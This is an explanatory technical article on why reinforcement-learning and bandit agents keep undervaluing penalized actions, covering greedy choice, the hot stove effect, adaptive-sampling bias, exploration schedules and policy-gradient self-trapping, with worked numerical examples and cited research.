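# Persistent undervaluation of penalized actions in reinforcement-learning agents

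## What an action value is and how a penalty lowers it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a building full of obstacles or a set of mathematics problems, and the environment returns a number called the reward. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to try actions and shift toward the ones that brought higher rewards.

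After a low or negative reward, an agent usually takes the penalized action less often or stops taking it. It then collects little or no further evidence about that action, including evidence that the bad result was a fluke. If the agent undervalued the action at that point, meaning its estimate was below the action's true value, the estimate can stay too low for as long as the agent runs. An observer can't tell an undervalued action from a bad one by watching the agent's behavior, because the agent avoids both.

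### Rewards, policies and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a basic loop in which the agent picks an action based on its internal state, receives an observation from the environment, and updates its state. The rule the agent uses to pick actions is called a policy, and it is usually a set of probabilities.

Reward is immediate, while value looks ahead. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, define the action value as the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in a situation *s*, takes action *a*, and follows its policy π from then on:

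q(s, a) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Because the value depends on what the agent does afterwards, the same action can be worth a lot to a skilled agent and very little to a clumsy one. In the simplest problems, where there is only one situation and no choice affects later ones, the action value is the action's average reward.

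The agent doesn't know this number and has to estimate it. Most methods do so with some version of one update:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (observed − old estimate)

The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the step size sets how much of that error the agent corrects at once.

Suppose an agent has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, so its true value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The risky action is better by an average of 0.1 per choice. The agent tries the risky action first and receives −1.

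If the agent keeps a plain average of past rewards, the step size on the *n*th try is 1/*n*. The first reward then overwrites the starting estimate, and the risky action's estimate becomes −1, which is 1.6 too low. With a constant step size of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0, the same reward lowers the estimate only to −0.1, a much smaller error. A greedy agent, which always chooses the action with the highest current estimate, behaves the same way in both cases. The safe action has the higher estimate, so the agent takes it from then on, and the risky action is left with a frozen estimate, one that never changes again.

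Designers choose a constant step size so that old rewards fade, but an action's old rewards fade only when the agent tries that action again. Sutton and Barto show that with step size α, each new reward from an action multiplies the weight of that action's earlier rewards by 1 − α. If the agent stores a separate value for each action, a million safe choices leave the penalized action's value at −1. In a neural network, training on one action can change the estimates of others. The value would recover quickly if the agent did return to the penalized action, since four wins in a row, worth +1 each, would raise a plain average from −1 to 0.6.

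### Whose experience the agent learns from

Whether an action's estimated value stays fixed depends on where the data come from. In on-policy learning, the agent learns only from actions chosen by the policy it is currently training. Off-policy learning uses experience from another policy, such as an older version of the agent, a conventional controller or a human expert. Sutton and Barto note that if an on-policy agent never takes an action, it has no returns to average for that action, so the estimate doesn't improve with experience.

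Off-policy data can fill the gap only if the other policy at least occasionally takes the actions whose values the agent is to learn, a condition called coverage. Using an off-policy algorithm doesn't guarantee coverage. Q-learning, the best-known off-policy method, estimates the values of the best policy regardless of which policy chooses the actions, but its convergence proof requires that updates continue for every action in every situation. A Q-learning agent that learned only from its own greedy choices would leave the risky action's value at −1, just as an on-policy agent would.

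### Agents that store no values

Some agents store an adjustable score for each action, often called a logit, rather than a value estimate that could be too low. A softmax policy turns these scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 1,000 to all of them doesn't change the agent's behavior. Sutton and Barto write that a score "has no interpretation in terms of reward."

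The simplest such learner in their book compares each reward with a baseline, the average of earlier rewards, and changes the score of the action it took by

step size × (reward − baseline) × (1 − probability of that action)

while the scores of the other actions move the opposite way. Let the two-action agent begin at 50–50 with a baseline of 0 and a step size of 0.5. The −1 lowers the risky score by 0.25 and raises the safe score by 0.25, and the probability of the risky action drops from 50% to about 38%. The agent will still try it fairly often, at least for now. The formula also shows that a penalty needn't be a negative number. Once the baseline stands at 0.5, a reward of 0.3 pushes an action's probability down too.

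For these agents, undervaluation instead means giving an action a lower probability than its true worth justifies. In the example, the risky action has the higher mean reward, so an agent that maximizes reward should end up taking it almost always. A probability that settles at 38% or keeps falling is therefore too low.

Many agents, called actor–critic agents, combine the two designs. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates values. The critic usually estimates one value for the whole situation rather than a value for each action. In that case, the only number the agent has for an avoided action is the actor's probability of choosing it.

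### Four ways a penalized action comes to be undervalued

The simplest cause is bad luck in noisy rewards. In the example, the action's true value was 0.6, but the agent happened to draw the one-in-five loss on its first try. A greedy agent that wins first and then loses also leaves, because its average drops to 0. The agent leaves whenever its plain average falls below 0.5, which happens once it has fewer than three wins per loss. A standard result on random walks implies that this would eventually happen to 75% of greedy agents, leaving them permanently on the worse action, although only 20% lose on the first try.

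Sutton and Barto found a similar result on a larger set of 2,000 tasks with ten actions each. They drew the true values from a normal distribution with variance 1 and added noise with the same variance to every reward. Over 1,000 steps, a greedy learner found the best action in only about a third of the tasks. In the rest, its first samples of the best action were low, so it stopped trying that action. Its average reward was about 1 per step, out of a possible 1.55 or so. The learner corrects overestimates but not underestimates, a kind of asymmetry that Denrell and March named the hot stove effect.

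A second cause is a change in the world after the penalty. Suppose the risky action used to win only 20% of the time. Its true value was then −0.6, and a low estimate was right. If the odds later improve to 80%, the estimate becomes wrong even though nothing in the agent has changed. In Sutton and Barto's maze example, a shorter path opens on the right after 3,000 steps, while the old route on the left stays usable. Their agent, which planned with a learned model of the maze, never switched. Its model contained no shortcut, so more planning only made a step to the right less likely. Occasional random actions helped little because finding the new path took many of them in a row. In a companion maze, the experimenters blocked the agent's usual path, and the agent found the new route after a while because the change interrupted what it was doing. An agent can go indefinitely without noticing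 an improvement to an action it has stopped taking.

By definition, an action's value depends on how the agent acts afterwards, so it can also change when the agent's behavior changes. In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task, each step gives a reward of −1, falling off the cliff gives −100, and the shortest path runs along the edge. An on-policy learner that picks a random action 10% of the time comes to prefer a longer path away from the edge, which is the better choice while it acts randomly that often. If the randomness gradually falls to zero, the path along the edge becomes the best one. A value the agent learned for that path while it was acting randomly, and never updated, would then be too low.

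*Pixel Reasoner* (2025) describes a harder version of this in models that can answer questions about images either by reasoning in text alone or by also performing visual operations on the image. The models are bad at the visual operations at first, so these bring more negative feedback than text does, which discourages the practice that would improve them. The paper calls this a "learning trap." The low estimate in such a trap may be accurate, since the action is worth little to the current agent. It is an undervaluation only compared with what the action would be worth to the agent after practice. Anyone who calls such an estimate wrong should therefore say which policy they have in mind, because testing the action with the current agent will confirm the low value.

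The remaining cause is a penalty assigned to the wrong action. In the example, the −1 might have been the delayed result of something the agent did one step before it chose the risky action. Working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment, and it is still a problem in training language models. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by its advantage, which here means how much better or worse its reward was than the group's average. Every step of an answer gets that same score, so, as *R³L* (2026) points out, a mistake in the last step counts against all the correct reasoning before it.

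*ForkGRPO* (2026), which trains diffusion language models (these fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it strictly from left to right), estimated how much each segment of an answer changed the expected final reward. By this estimate, roughly 8% to 38% of the segments in failed answers had improved the chance of success, and a uniform penalty would have discouraged them too. The opposite error, crediting a harmful segment in a successful answer, was rarer, at about 1% to 5%. Methods that vary the penalty from step to step, such as GiGPO, can also misplace blame. *My FAULT* (2026) had a separate language model mark the decisive error in 300 failed attempts at multi-step tasks, and GiGPO's heaviest penalty usually fell several steps after that error.

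These figures measure how often penalties are misplaced, not how often good steps end up undervalued. A sound step that appears in failed answers will also appear in successful ones and be credited there. Sutton and Barto show that the basic policy-gradient method's updates point in the right direction on average, though each one is noisy. The effect of a misplaced penalty therefore often averages out with more samples. But early penalties can make the step so rare that those later samples never occur.

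### When staying away is right

Most actions that an agent avoids are worth avoiding. An agent that has learned not to walk off a cliff doesn't need a more exact estimate of how bad the fall would be. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that learners who sample an option less after it disappoints them will on average underestimate it. Denrell still accepts the practice, because it isn't sensible to keep sampling an option a fixed number of times if the first trials show that it yields much less reward than the others. Some designers go further and deliberately set estimates low wherever data are scarce, a policy known as pessimism.

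An estimate can also be badly wrong without reducing the agent's reward. Each time the agent avoids an action, it loses the true value of that action minus the true value of the one it takes instead, if the difference is positive. In the example, the loss is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 per choice, or about 100 units of reward over 1,000 choices. If the safe action had a true value of 0.7, the agent would lose nothing by avoiding the risky one, although the estimate of −1 would still be 1.6 too low. A larger error does not necessarily mean a larger loss either. The agent with the constant step size, whose estimate is −0.1, loses the same 0.1 per choice as the agent whose estimate is −1.

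Whether an error needs correcting therefore depends less on its size than on how the action compares with the alternative. That comparison can change. If the safe action gave a reward of 0.7 for a long time and then dropped to 0.3, the agent would observe the drop at once, since it takes that action every time. It would still keep choosing the safe action, because 0.3 is well above −1, and the previously harmless error would now reduce its reward by 0.3 per choice.

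## Checking whether the agent will try the action again

An agent can correct its underestimate of an action's value by itself only if it takes the action again. Adding up the probabilities that it chooses the action at each remaining step gives the expected number of new tries. If that number is zero, the estimate will not change. Otherwise, the next step is to check whether that many tries are enough to correct the error.

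Agents that do try the action again also tend to underestimate its value, because they retry it less often after bad luck than after good luck.

### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction: The Hot Stove Effect* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes this asymmetry in people and organizations. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March argued that such avoidance can make learners look averse to risk and novelty even if they have no such preference. Learning more slowly or less precisely weakens the effect, but it also makes learners stay longer with options that are in fact bad.

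A learner can undervalue an option even if it doesn't avoid the option completely. In an example from Denrell, an option's rewards follow a normal distribution with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples. If their average is positive, it takes ten more, and otherwise only one more. It then averages all its samples. The expected average is −0.141 instead of 0. In Denrell's simulation, 58.7% of the averages were below 0 (the exact share is 58.5%).

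The error comes from the unequal sample sizes, not from the averaging. Suppose the first two samples average +1, for a sum of 2. Ten more samples add nothing to the sum on average, so the expected final estimate is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the learner takes only one more sample, and the expected estimate is −2/3. Both starts are equally likely, but the later samples remove most of the overestimate and only a third of the underestimate.

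Denrell's general formula covers a learner who takes *k* samples first, then *h* more if their average exceeds a threshold *c* and *l* more if it doesn't:

expected error = −σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)] × exp(−c²k / 2σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and *c* is also the distance between the threshold and the true mean, since the true mean is 0. The error grows with the noise, reaching −0.705 at σ = 5, and is zero if *h* equals *l*. It also shrinks as the threshold moves away from the true mean, because the first average then rarely lands on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. Chance has a large effect in the running example, because the risky action is worth 0.6 and the agent abandons it when its estimate falls below 0.5. Setting *l* to 0 describes a learner that stops trying the action entirely after a bad start. The expected error is then −0.235, and about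 68% of the averages are too low.

Denrell proved that the expected average is too low for any reward distribution, not only the normal distribution, if a higher first average always leads to a larger second sample. The same holds for a learner with a constant step size that starts from a correct estimate, because the fewer times it tries the action again, the more weight the first sample keeps.

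A Bayesian learner might avoid this problem, because it starts from a prior, a distribution describing which values are likely, and gives less weight to small samples. Suppose the learner knows that the true values of many options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its final estimates then average exactly 0 across options, whatever rule it uses to set the sample size. This is because a rational learner's current estimate is already its best forecast of its later estimate. If it could foresee a fall, it would already have lowered the estimate.

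Even so, most Bayesian learners in the example end up with a belief below 0, although only half of the true values are. The share rises from 53.4% when the variance of the reward noise is 1 to 55.9% at a variance of 5 and 57.7% at 25 (Denrell's text attaches the last figure to a variance of 5). The low beliefs are based on only three samples, so they stay closer to the prior mean than the high beliefs, which are based on twelve. Fewer high beliefs are therefore enough to offset the low ones in the average.

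This is little help in judging one particular action, because the average is right only across all the options the prior describes, and only if the prior is correct. If an option's true value is 5, a Bayesian learner with this prior and a noise variance of 1 will on average estimate its value at 2.5 after one sample.

### Averages from data the agent chose

Statisticians study the same problem in multi-armed bandits, which are learning problems with a single situation and several actions, like a row of slot machines. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that an agent's plain averages are too low in expectation for every action, including the best one, if its rule for choosing meets two conditions:

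- **Exploit:** if the rule picks an action, it would also have picked it with a higher average from the same number of samples.
- **Independence of irrelevant options:** if the rule passes over an action, that action's results don't affect which of the others it picks.

With only two actions, the first condition is enough. Greedy choice meets both conditions, with or without a fixed share of random actions. The bias is zero only if the number of times the agent tries an action doesn't depend on that action's results.

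Nie and colleagues worked out a case small enough to check by hand. Two actions pay 1 with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, and otherwise 0. The agent tries each once and then repeats the one that did better, taking the first action if they tie. After these three tries the expected errors are

- first action: −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂
- second action: −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁)

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the errors are −0.04 and −0.025, so here the better action has the larger one.

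How the agent chooses actions matters more over longer runs. Nie and colleagues simulated greedy agents with two actions worth 1 and 0.75 and a noise variance of 1. The average bias was −0.32 after 16 rounds and still −0.2 after 1,000. The bias essentially disappeared in long runs for agents that chose at random 10% of the time.

The theorem applies to an action and a stopping time that the analyst fixes in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, showed how much depends on this. They derived a general formula for the error:

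bias = −Cov(average, number of tries) / expected number of tries

If an action tends to be tried more when its average is high by luck, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. But the bias can become positive if when to stop also depends on the data. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and an experimenter stops at the first 1. The expected average is then 0.69 instead of 0.5.

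The bias can also become positive when the action to report is chosen using the data. Shin and colleagues proved this for lil'UCB, a method for finding the best action. It stops once one action has received a large enough share of the tries, then reports that action, whose average is always too high in expectation. They call the earlier paper's title misleading for practitioners, who might conclude that a bandit's estimates are always biased low.

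The favored action ranks first partly because of good luck, so its estimate tends to be too high. An avoided action that stands out for its low estimate has probably had some bad luck, so the gap between the two estimates tends to be larger than the true gap.

Even when an agent explores, the bias fades slowly. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, analyzed UCB1, a standard method that adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried actions. They measured the bias relative to the standard error, the usual size of chance errors in an average. For every action except a uniquely best one, this ratio shrinks only as 1/√(log T), where T is the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million lowers it by only 29%.

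The bias matters most in practice when several actions tie for best. Wang and colleagues considered a standard test of whether an action is worth less than a stated value, with three such tied actions, 1,000 steps and a reward standard deviation of 0.99. They calculated that a test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 6.8% of the time. UCB1 tries inferior actions so rarely that chance errors outweigh the bias. An analyst studying an action the agent has mostly avoided should therefore worry first about the small sample.

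### How a greedy agent drops the best action

A greedy agent may never try an action again. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with two actions that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and otherwise 0. The agent tries each once. With probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the good action gives 0 and the bad one gives 1. The good action's average is then 0, while the bad action's average always stays above 0 because it includes a reward of 1. The agent therefore takes the bad action forever and loses an average of 0.8 reward per step compared with taking the good one.

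A 1% risk is small, but it comes from a case where the two actions' values are almost as far apart as possible. In the running example the values are close, and 75% of greedy agents with plain averages eventually abandon the better, risky action. With a constant step size of 0.1, all of them do. Even if a long winning streak has raised the risky action's estimate to 1, three losses in a row lower it to 0.8, 0.62 and then 0.46, which is below the safe action's 0.5. Any three consecutive tries have only a 0.8% chance of all being losses, but an agent that keeps taking the action will eventually lose three times in a row.

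Such failures can occur in ordinary problems. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a sequence of users who each make a few choices and pass their results on to the next user, as people might when they share their experiences with an AI system. Each user has some reason to explore, because an early discovery improves their own later choices. Yet in every problem with two actions, 0-or-1 rewards, a known prior and a small cost per choice, the users have a positive probability of giving up on the better action for good. This holds for any fixed number of choices per user, and it makes the expected loss grow in proportion to time. Earlier work by Banihashem and others showed that starting with many samples of each action doesn't remove the danger.

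Yet a greedy agent sometimes does better than one that explores. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, showed that a greedy agent with 0-or-1 rewards almost surely settles on a single action eventually. Its expected loss therefore has two parts: the probability of settling on a worse action multiplied by the gap in value and the number of steps, and a limited loss from trying worse actions before settling. An exploring agent reduces the first part but keeps losing reward by exploring, and in a short run this loss can exceed the reduction.

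In the running example, suppose the agent must try the risky action about 27 times to correct its estimate. If the action is worth 0.6, each try earns 0.1 more than the safe action on average. But the action might instead win only 20% of the time. Its value would then be −0.6, so each try would earn 1.1 less than the safe action on average, and the 27 tries would lose about 30 units of reward. An agent with 200 choices left could therefore gain at most 20 units by checking, but might lose about 30. With 10,000 choices left, it could gain up to 1,000.

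Greedy choice also does little harm when many actions are nearly as good as the best. Jedor and colleagues proved an upper bound on a greedy agent's total loss over T steps. The term for missing all the good actions is

T × exp(−Nε²/2)

where N is the number of actions within ε of the best. With ε = 0.1, this term is 61% of T if there are 100 such actions but only 0.7% if there are 1,000. The agent still drops many good actions after one bad result, and their estimates stay too low, but it soon finds another that is almost as good. In one problem with a continuous range of actions, the bound for a greedy agent was better than the bound for MOSS, a method designed to do well in the worst case, up to about 12,000 steps. Greedy choice can also succeed where trying one action gives the agent information about others, which isn't possible if it learns each value separately.

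### How often the agent has to return

Q-learning has an exact condition for correcting every estimate. The theorem goes back to Watkins and Dayan (1992), and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states it for a finite number of situations and actions and for bounded rewards. The estimates converge to the true values of the best policy with probability one if

- the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, and
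- for each action in each situation, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

The requirement on the sum lets the agent overcome an initial error of any size, and the requirement on the squares makes the noise die out. The plain average's step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) verified the convergence of Q-learning in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

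The two conditions depend on each other, because an action's step sizes count only when the agent takes it. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026), which studies agents trying to reach a goal, makes this point and warns that a fixed share of random choices guarantees the agent will keep trying every action only if it can keep returning to every situation. If it enters a region with no exit, random choices can't bring it back to the actions outside.

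The guarantee does not hold without some randomness. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) reports simulations of agents that learned from their own choices and picked 1%, 5%, 8% or 10% of their actions at random. A smaller random share slowed learning but brought the final policy closer to the best one. With no random actions, the agent did not converge.

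SARSA is the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning. It updates each estimate with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, rather than the value of the best one. Its estimates therefore reflect the reward lost to the agent's random choices, so to learn the values of the best policy, the agent must also eventually stop choosing at random. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives the standard result, which requires the policy to keep trying every action in every situation that it visits infinitely often and to become greedy in the limit. Murphy calls such a policy GLIE, for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", and gives the example of a policy whose share of random actions falls gradually to zero.

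How gradually it falls makes an enormous difference. Suppose the risky action's estimate stands at −1 and the step size is 0.1. Each try removes a tenth of the error on average, so after *n* tries the expected estimate is

0.6 − 1.6 × 0.9ⁿ

The expected estimate first exceeds 0.5, the value of the safe action, at *n* = 27. A lucky agent needs fewer tries, but at least 14 even if it wins every time. Starting from −0.1 instead of −1 helps surprisingly little, since the expected estimate still takes 19 tries to pass 0.5.

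Until then, the agent takes the risky action only when it chooses at random, and half of its random choices are the safe action. If 10% of choices are random, it tries the risky action on 5% of steps and needs about 27/0.05 = 540 steps. The table compares this schedule with others. It counts steps from the start of the run at *t* = 1 and includes only random tries.

| Random share at step *t* | Expected tries in 1,000 steps | Expected tries in 1 million steps | Steps until 27 expected tries |
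|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0 | never |
| 10% | 50 | 50,000 | 540 |
| 1/√t | 31 | 999 | about 770 |
| 1/t | 3.7 | 7.2 | about 10²³ |
| 0.1 × 0.99ᵗ | 5 | 5 | never |

Choosing at random with probability 1/*t* at step *t* meets the condition, because the expected number of tries grows without limit. But that number grows only like half the logarithm of the number of steps. At a million steps per second, the agent would need billions of years to reach an expected 27 tries. A convergence theorem therefore doesn't show that an agent will correct its estimate in a run of feasible length.

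A share of 0.1 × 0.99ᵗ fails the condition. On average, the agent tries the action about 5 times over its whole life, and after five tries the expected estimate is still −0.34. Since the agent needs at least 14 tries even with perfect luck, its chance of ever recovering is below 0.1%. This schedule looks much like ordinary exploration for the first hundred steps or so, so someone who watched only the start of training could easily miss the problem.

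The share 1/√*t* also falls to zero, but slowly enough to be useful. With it, the agent would reach 27 expected tries in about 770 steps. These figures assume that the bad luck comes at the start of the run. If the penalty arrives after a million steps, the same schedule needs about 55,000 more steps, while a constant 10% still needs 540. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes this drawback of decaying exploration, where the agent may settle on the best actions but loses its ability to adapt. The wait also grows if the action is seldom available. If it is available only once every 100 steps, the 540 steps become 54,000.

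Even if the agent tries the risky action endlessly, its estimate won't converge if the step size stays at 0.1, because the squares of the step sizes then add up to infinity. The estimate recovers from its low value but keeps fluctuating around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.18, while the safe action's value is only 0.1 lower. Whenever a few losses push the estimate below 0.5, the agent goes from taking the risky action on 95% of steps to taking it on 5%, so low estimates last much longer than high ones. In the long run, if the agent chooses at random 10% of the time, its estimate would be below 0.5 on roughly 88% of steps, and it would take the better action on only about 16%. With a plain average, the same agent would eventually take the better action on 95% of steps, but it would adapt more and more slowly to changes in the odds.

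## Estimating how long a policy-gradient learner stays away from the action

An agent with a softmax policy always has some chance of trying the penalized action again. How long the agent takes to return to it regularly depends on the action's current probability, its advantage, and the learning rate, which is the step size of the score updates.

### How fast a score moves

Let π(a) be the probability of action *a*, α the learning rate, R the reward and *b* the baseline. Under the update rule from the first section, taking action *a* changes its score by α(R − b)(1 − π(a)) and the score of every other action *i* by −α(R − b)π(i). Weighting these changes by how often they occur gives the average change per step. The baseline cancels, which leaves

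average change in the score of a = α × π(a) × (mean reward of a − average reward of the policy)

The last bracket is the action's advantage. If the learning rate is small, the chance variation in single steps largely averages out and the scores, written θ, follow a smooth path. Let one unit of time stand for 1/α steps. The path then obeys

dθ(a)/dt = π(a) × advantage(a)

Mei and Osband (2026) use this equation in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* to explain why learners linger at policies that almost always pick one inferior action. The best action has a positive advantage, so its score always rises on this path. But the agent learns from an action only by taking it, so a rare action's score rises slowly however good the action is.

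In the running example, let *p* be the probability of the risky action, worth 0.6, against the safe action's 0.5. The policy's average reward is 0.5 + 0.1p. The risky action's advantage is 0.1(1 − p) and the safe action's is −0.1p, so the gap between their scores changes at a rate of 0.2p(1 − p). For the probability itself this gives

dp/dt = 0.2 p²(1 − p)²

The square makes recovery slow. One factor of *p* appears because the agent seldom takes the action, and the other because a given rise in the score adds little to a probability that is already tiny. Integrating from a starting probability p₀ to one half gives the waiting time

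t = 5 × [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

For a different gap in value between the two actions, the 5 becomes 1/(2 × gap). The table gives the times in steps for a learning rate of 0.05.

| Starting probability | Units of time to reach one half | Steps | Expected tries of the risky action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 66 | 1,300 | 310 |
| 1% | 541 | 10,800 | 560 |
| 0.1% | 5,064 | 101,000 | 790 |
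| 0.0001% | 5 million | 100 million | 1,480 |

Lowering the action's starting probability from 1% to 0.1% makes the wait about nine times as long but raises the number of tries needed by only about 40%. The wait grows mainly because evidence arrives far less often when the learner rarely tries the action.

One early penalty does little harm by this measure. In the earlier example, a single loss took the risky action from 50% to about 38%, and the formula gives a recovery time of 10 units, or about 20 steps at the step size of 0.5 used there. A longer run of bad results, or a change in the environment, can do much more harm. Suppose the risky action is worth −0.6 at first. Starting from even odds, its probability falls to 1% in 49 units. If its value then rises to 0.6, returning to even odds takes 541 units, eleven times as long, because the action is now worth only 0.1 more than the safe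 one, whereas before it was worth 1.1 less.

For small probabilities the first term dominates, so a rough estimate of the wait in steps is 1/(2 × gap × p₀ × α). Nobody knows the true gap in advance, but an observer can use the smallest gap worth correcting and compare the result with the number of steps left. With more than two actions, the estimate can be far too low.

### How worse actions protect the favorite

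With two actions, the better one always gains on the other on average. A third action can reverse this. The advantage of the action the policy favors is its reward minus the policy's average reward, and any worse action pulls that average down. The favored action then has a positive advantage even though it isn't the best. Because its probability is close to 1, its score rises at nearly the full rate. The best action has a larger advantage but a tiny probability, so its score rises more slowly. Mei and Osband call this self-trapping.

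They give a condition for three actions with rewards r₁ > r₂ > r₃ when the policy almost always picks the second. The best action gains on the favorite only if

π(1)/π(3) ≥ (r₂ − r₃) / (2(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose the running example had a third, bad action that always gives −0.5. The right-hand side is then 1/0.2 = 5, so the risky action must be at least five times as likely as the bad one. If the probabilities are 1% for the risky action, 5% for the bad one and 94% for the safe one, the average reward is 0.451. The risky action has an advantage of 0.149 and the safe action has an advantage of 0.049, but the safe action's score rises about 31 times as fast.

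The trap does loosen, because the bad action also loses probability and so affects the average less, but by then the risky action has become much less likely. Solving the equations for this case shows that the risky action's probability falls for about the first 2,000 units of time, to roughly 0.14%, and reaches one half only after about 8,000. Without the bad action, it took 541 units to reach one half from the same 1% start. A plainly bad action that the agent hardly ever takes can thus lengthen the wait about fifteenfold.

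In Mei and Osband's example, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, so the learner initially favors the worst action. It leaves that action easily because both alternatives are much better. But the second-best action starts out five times as likely as the best one, so its score rises faster and it becomes the most likely action first. The standard policy gradient needed over 7,000 iterations to get away from the inferior actions. The average reward would have climbed to about 0.9 and stayed there, which on its own looks much like successful training.

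### Giving less weight to penalties on rare actions

Mei and Osband study a modified update designed to remove the trap. It multiplies each action's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1,

weight = σ(advantage × surprisal / η)

where surprisal is −log π(a), a number that is large for rare actions, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and η is an adjustable temperature. A rare action that turns out well gets a weight near 1, and a rare action that turns out badly gets a weight near 0. As the temperature goes to zero, the update drops every contribution with a negative advantage. The bad action in the three-action example would then no longer inflate the favorite's score.

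In simulations with rewards of 1, 1 − Δ and 0, Mei and Osband shrank the gap Δ from 0.5 to 0.01. The standard method's escape time grew faster than 1/Δ, while the modified method's grew roughly in proportion to 1/Δ. They also tested both methods on a neural network that received a reward of 1 for each handwritten digit it identified correctly. They first trained the network to give one fixed wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then let it learn from reward for another 10,000. The longer the initial training lasted, the more errors the standard method still made at the end, while the modified method's error rate hardly changed.

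The abstract describes the new bound on escape time as logarithmic in the ratio of the favorite's probability to the best action's. But the bound also has the total probability of all the non-favorite actions in its denominator, so it still becomes very large when the learner hardly ever tries anything else. The method helps against self-trapping but doesn't remove the delay from rarely trying an action. With only two actions there is no trap to remove, and the zero-temperature update is slightly slower than the ordinary one, needing 576 units instead of 541 to climb from 1% to one half in the running example.

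Discounting penalties can also cause the opposite error, in which the learner keeps taking an action it should avoid. Mei and Osband construct a case with two equally likely situations, where a single parameter sets the probability of taking an action in both. The action gives +10 in one situation and −100 in the other, while the alternative gives 0, so the learner should never take the action. The ordinary gradient finds this policy. The zero-temperature version settles at a probability of 1/11 (about 9.1%) and loses about 4 units of reward per episode on average, because it leaves out the direct effect of the −100. At a temperature of 1, the learner settles at about 11.6%. The proofs of escape assume a separate score for each action in each situation, which a neural network doesn't have, although the digit experiment shows that the method can still work with a neural network.

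### How quickly a learner commits

The smooth path describes the average of many small updates. A single run can do much worse, because the agent may by chance pick the same inferior action many times in a row and give it a higher probability each time.

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure this tendency with the committal rate. The committal rate of an action *a* describes how fast the total probability of the other actions, 1 − π(a), would shrink if the agent sampled *a* at every step from the start. It is the largest power κ for which this probability shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^κ (strictly, the supremum of such powers). They proved that a learner is certain to converge to the best action only if the committal rate of every worse action is at most 1.

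The threshold comes from adding up the agent's small chances of trying another action at each step. If those chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability of T identical choices in a row is 1/(T + 1), which goes to zero, so the agent eventually tries another action. If the chances halve at every step instead, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, the probability that it never does is about 29%.

For positive rewards and no baseline, the ordinary softmax gradient has a committal rate of exactly 1. Its update includes the factor 1 − π(a), so an action that is already almost certain gains almost nothing from another good result. The natural policy gradient, a rescaled variant on which the widely used methods TRPO and PPO build, lacks this factor. It adds α(R − b)/π(a) to the score of the action taken, and without a baseline its committal rate is infinite. With exact gradients it learns much faster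 than the ordinary method, but when it learns from its own samples it has a positive probability of settling permanently on any of the worse actions.

Mei and colleagues show that this is a general trade-off. A learner can't both reach the best policy with certainty and converge faster than 1/t unless it has outside information that lets it treat the best action differently from the rest. A designer who prefers speed can run several independent copies and keep the best one. The number of copies needed grows only logarithmically as the acceptable failure rate shrinks. Their analysis assumes that each action always gives the same reward.

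The baseline does not change the average update, but it strongly affects how readily a learner commits to an action. Suppose the risky action has a probability of 1%, the learning rate is 0.05, and the agent makes 200 safe choices in a row, which has a probability of about 13%. Each safe choice gives a reward of 0.5. With a baseline of 0, each reward is above the baseline and reinforces the safe action, so the ordinary gradient lowers the risky action's probability to 0.91%. With a baseline of 0.5, the rewards equal the baseline and the probability stays at 1%. With a baseline of 1, the rewards are below the baseline and the probability rises to 1.11%. The natural gradient with a baseline of 0 lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.007%.

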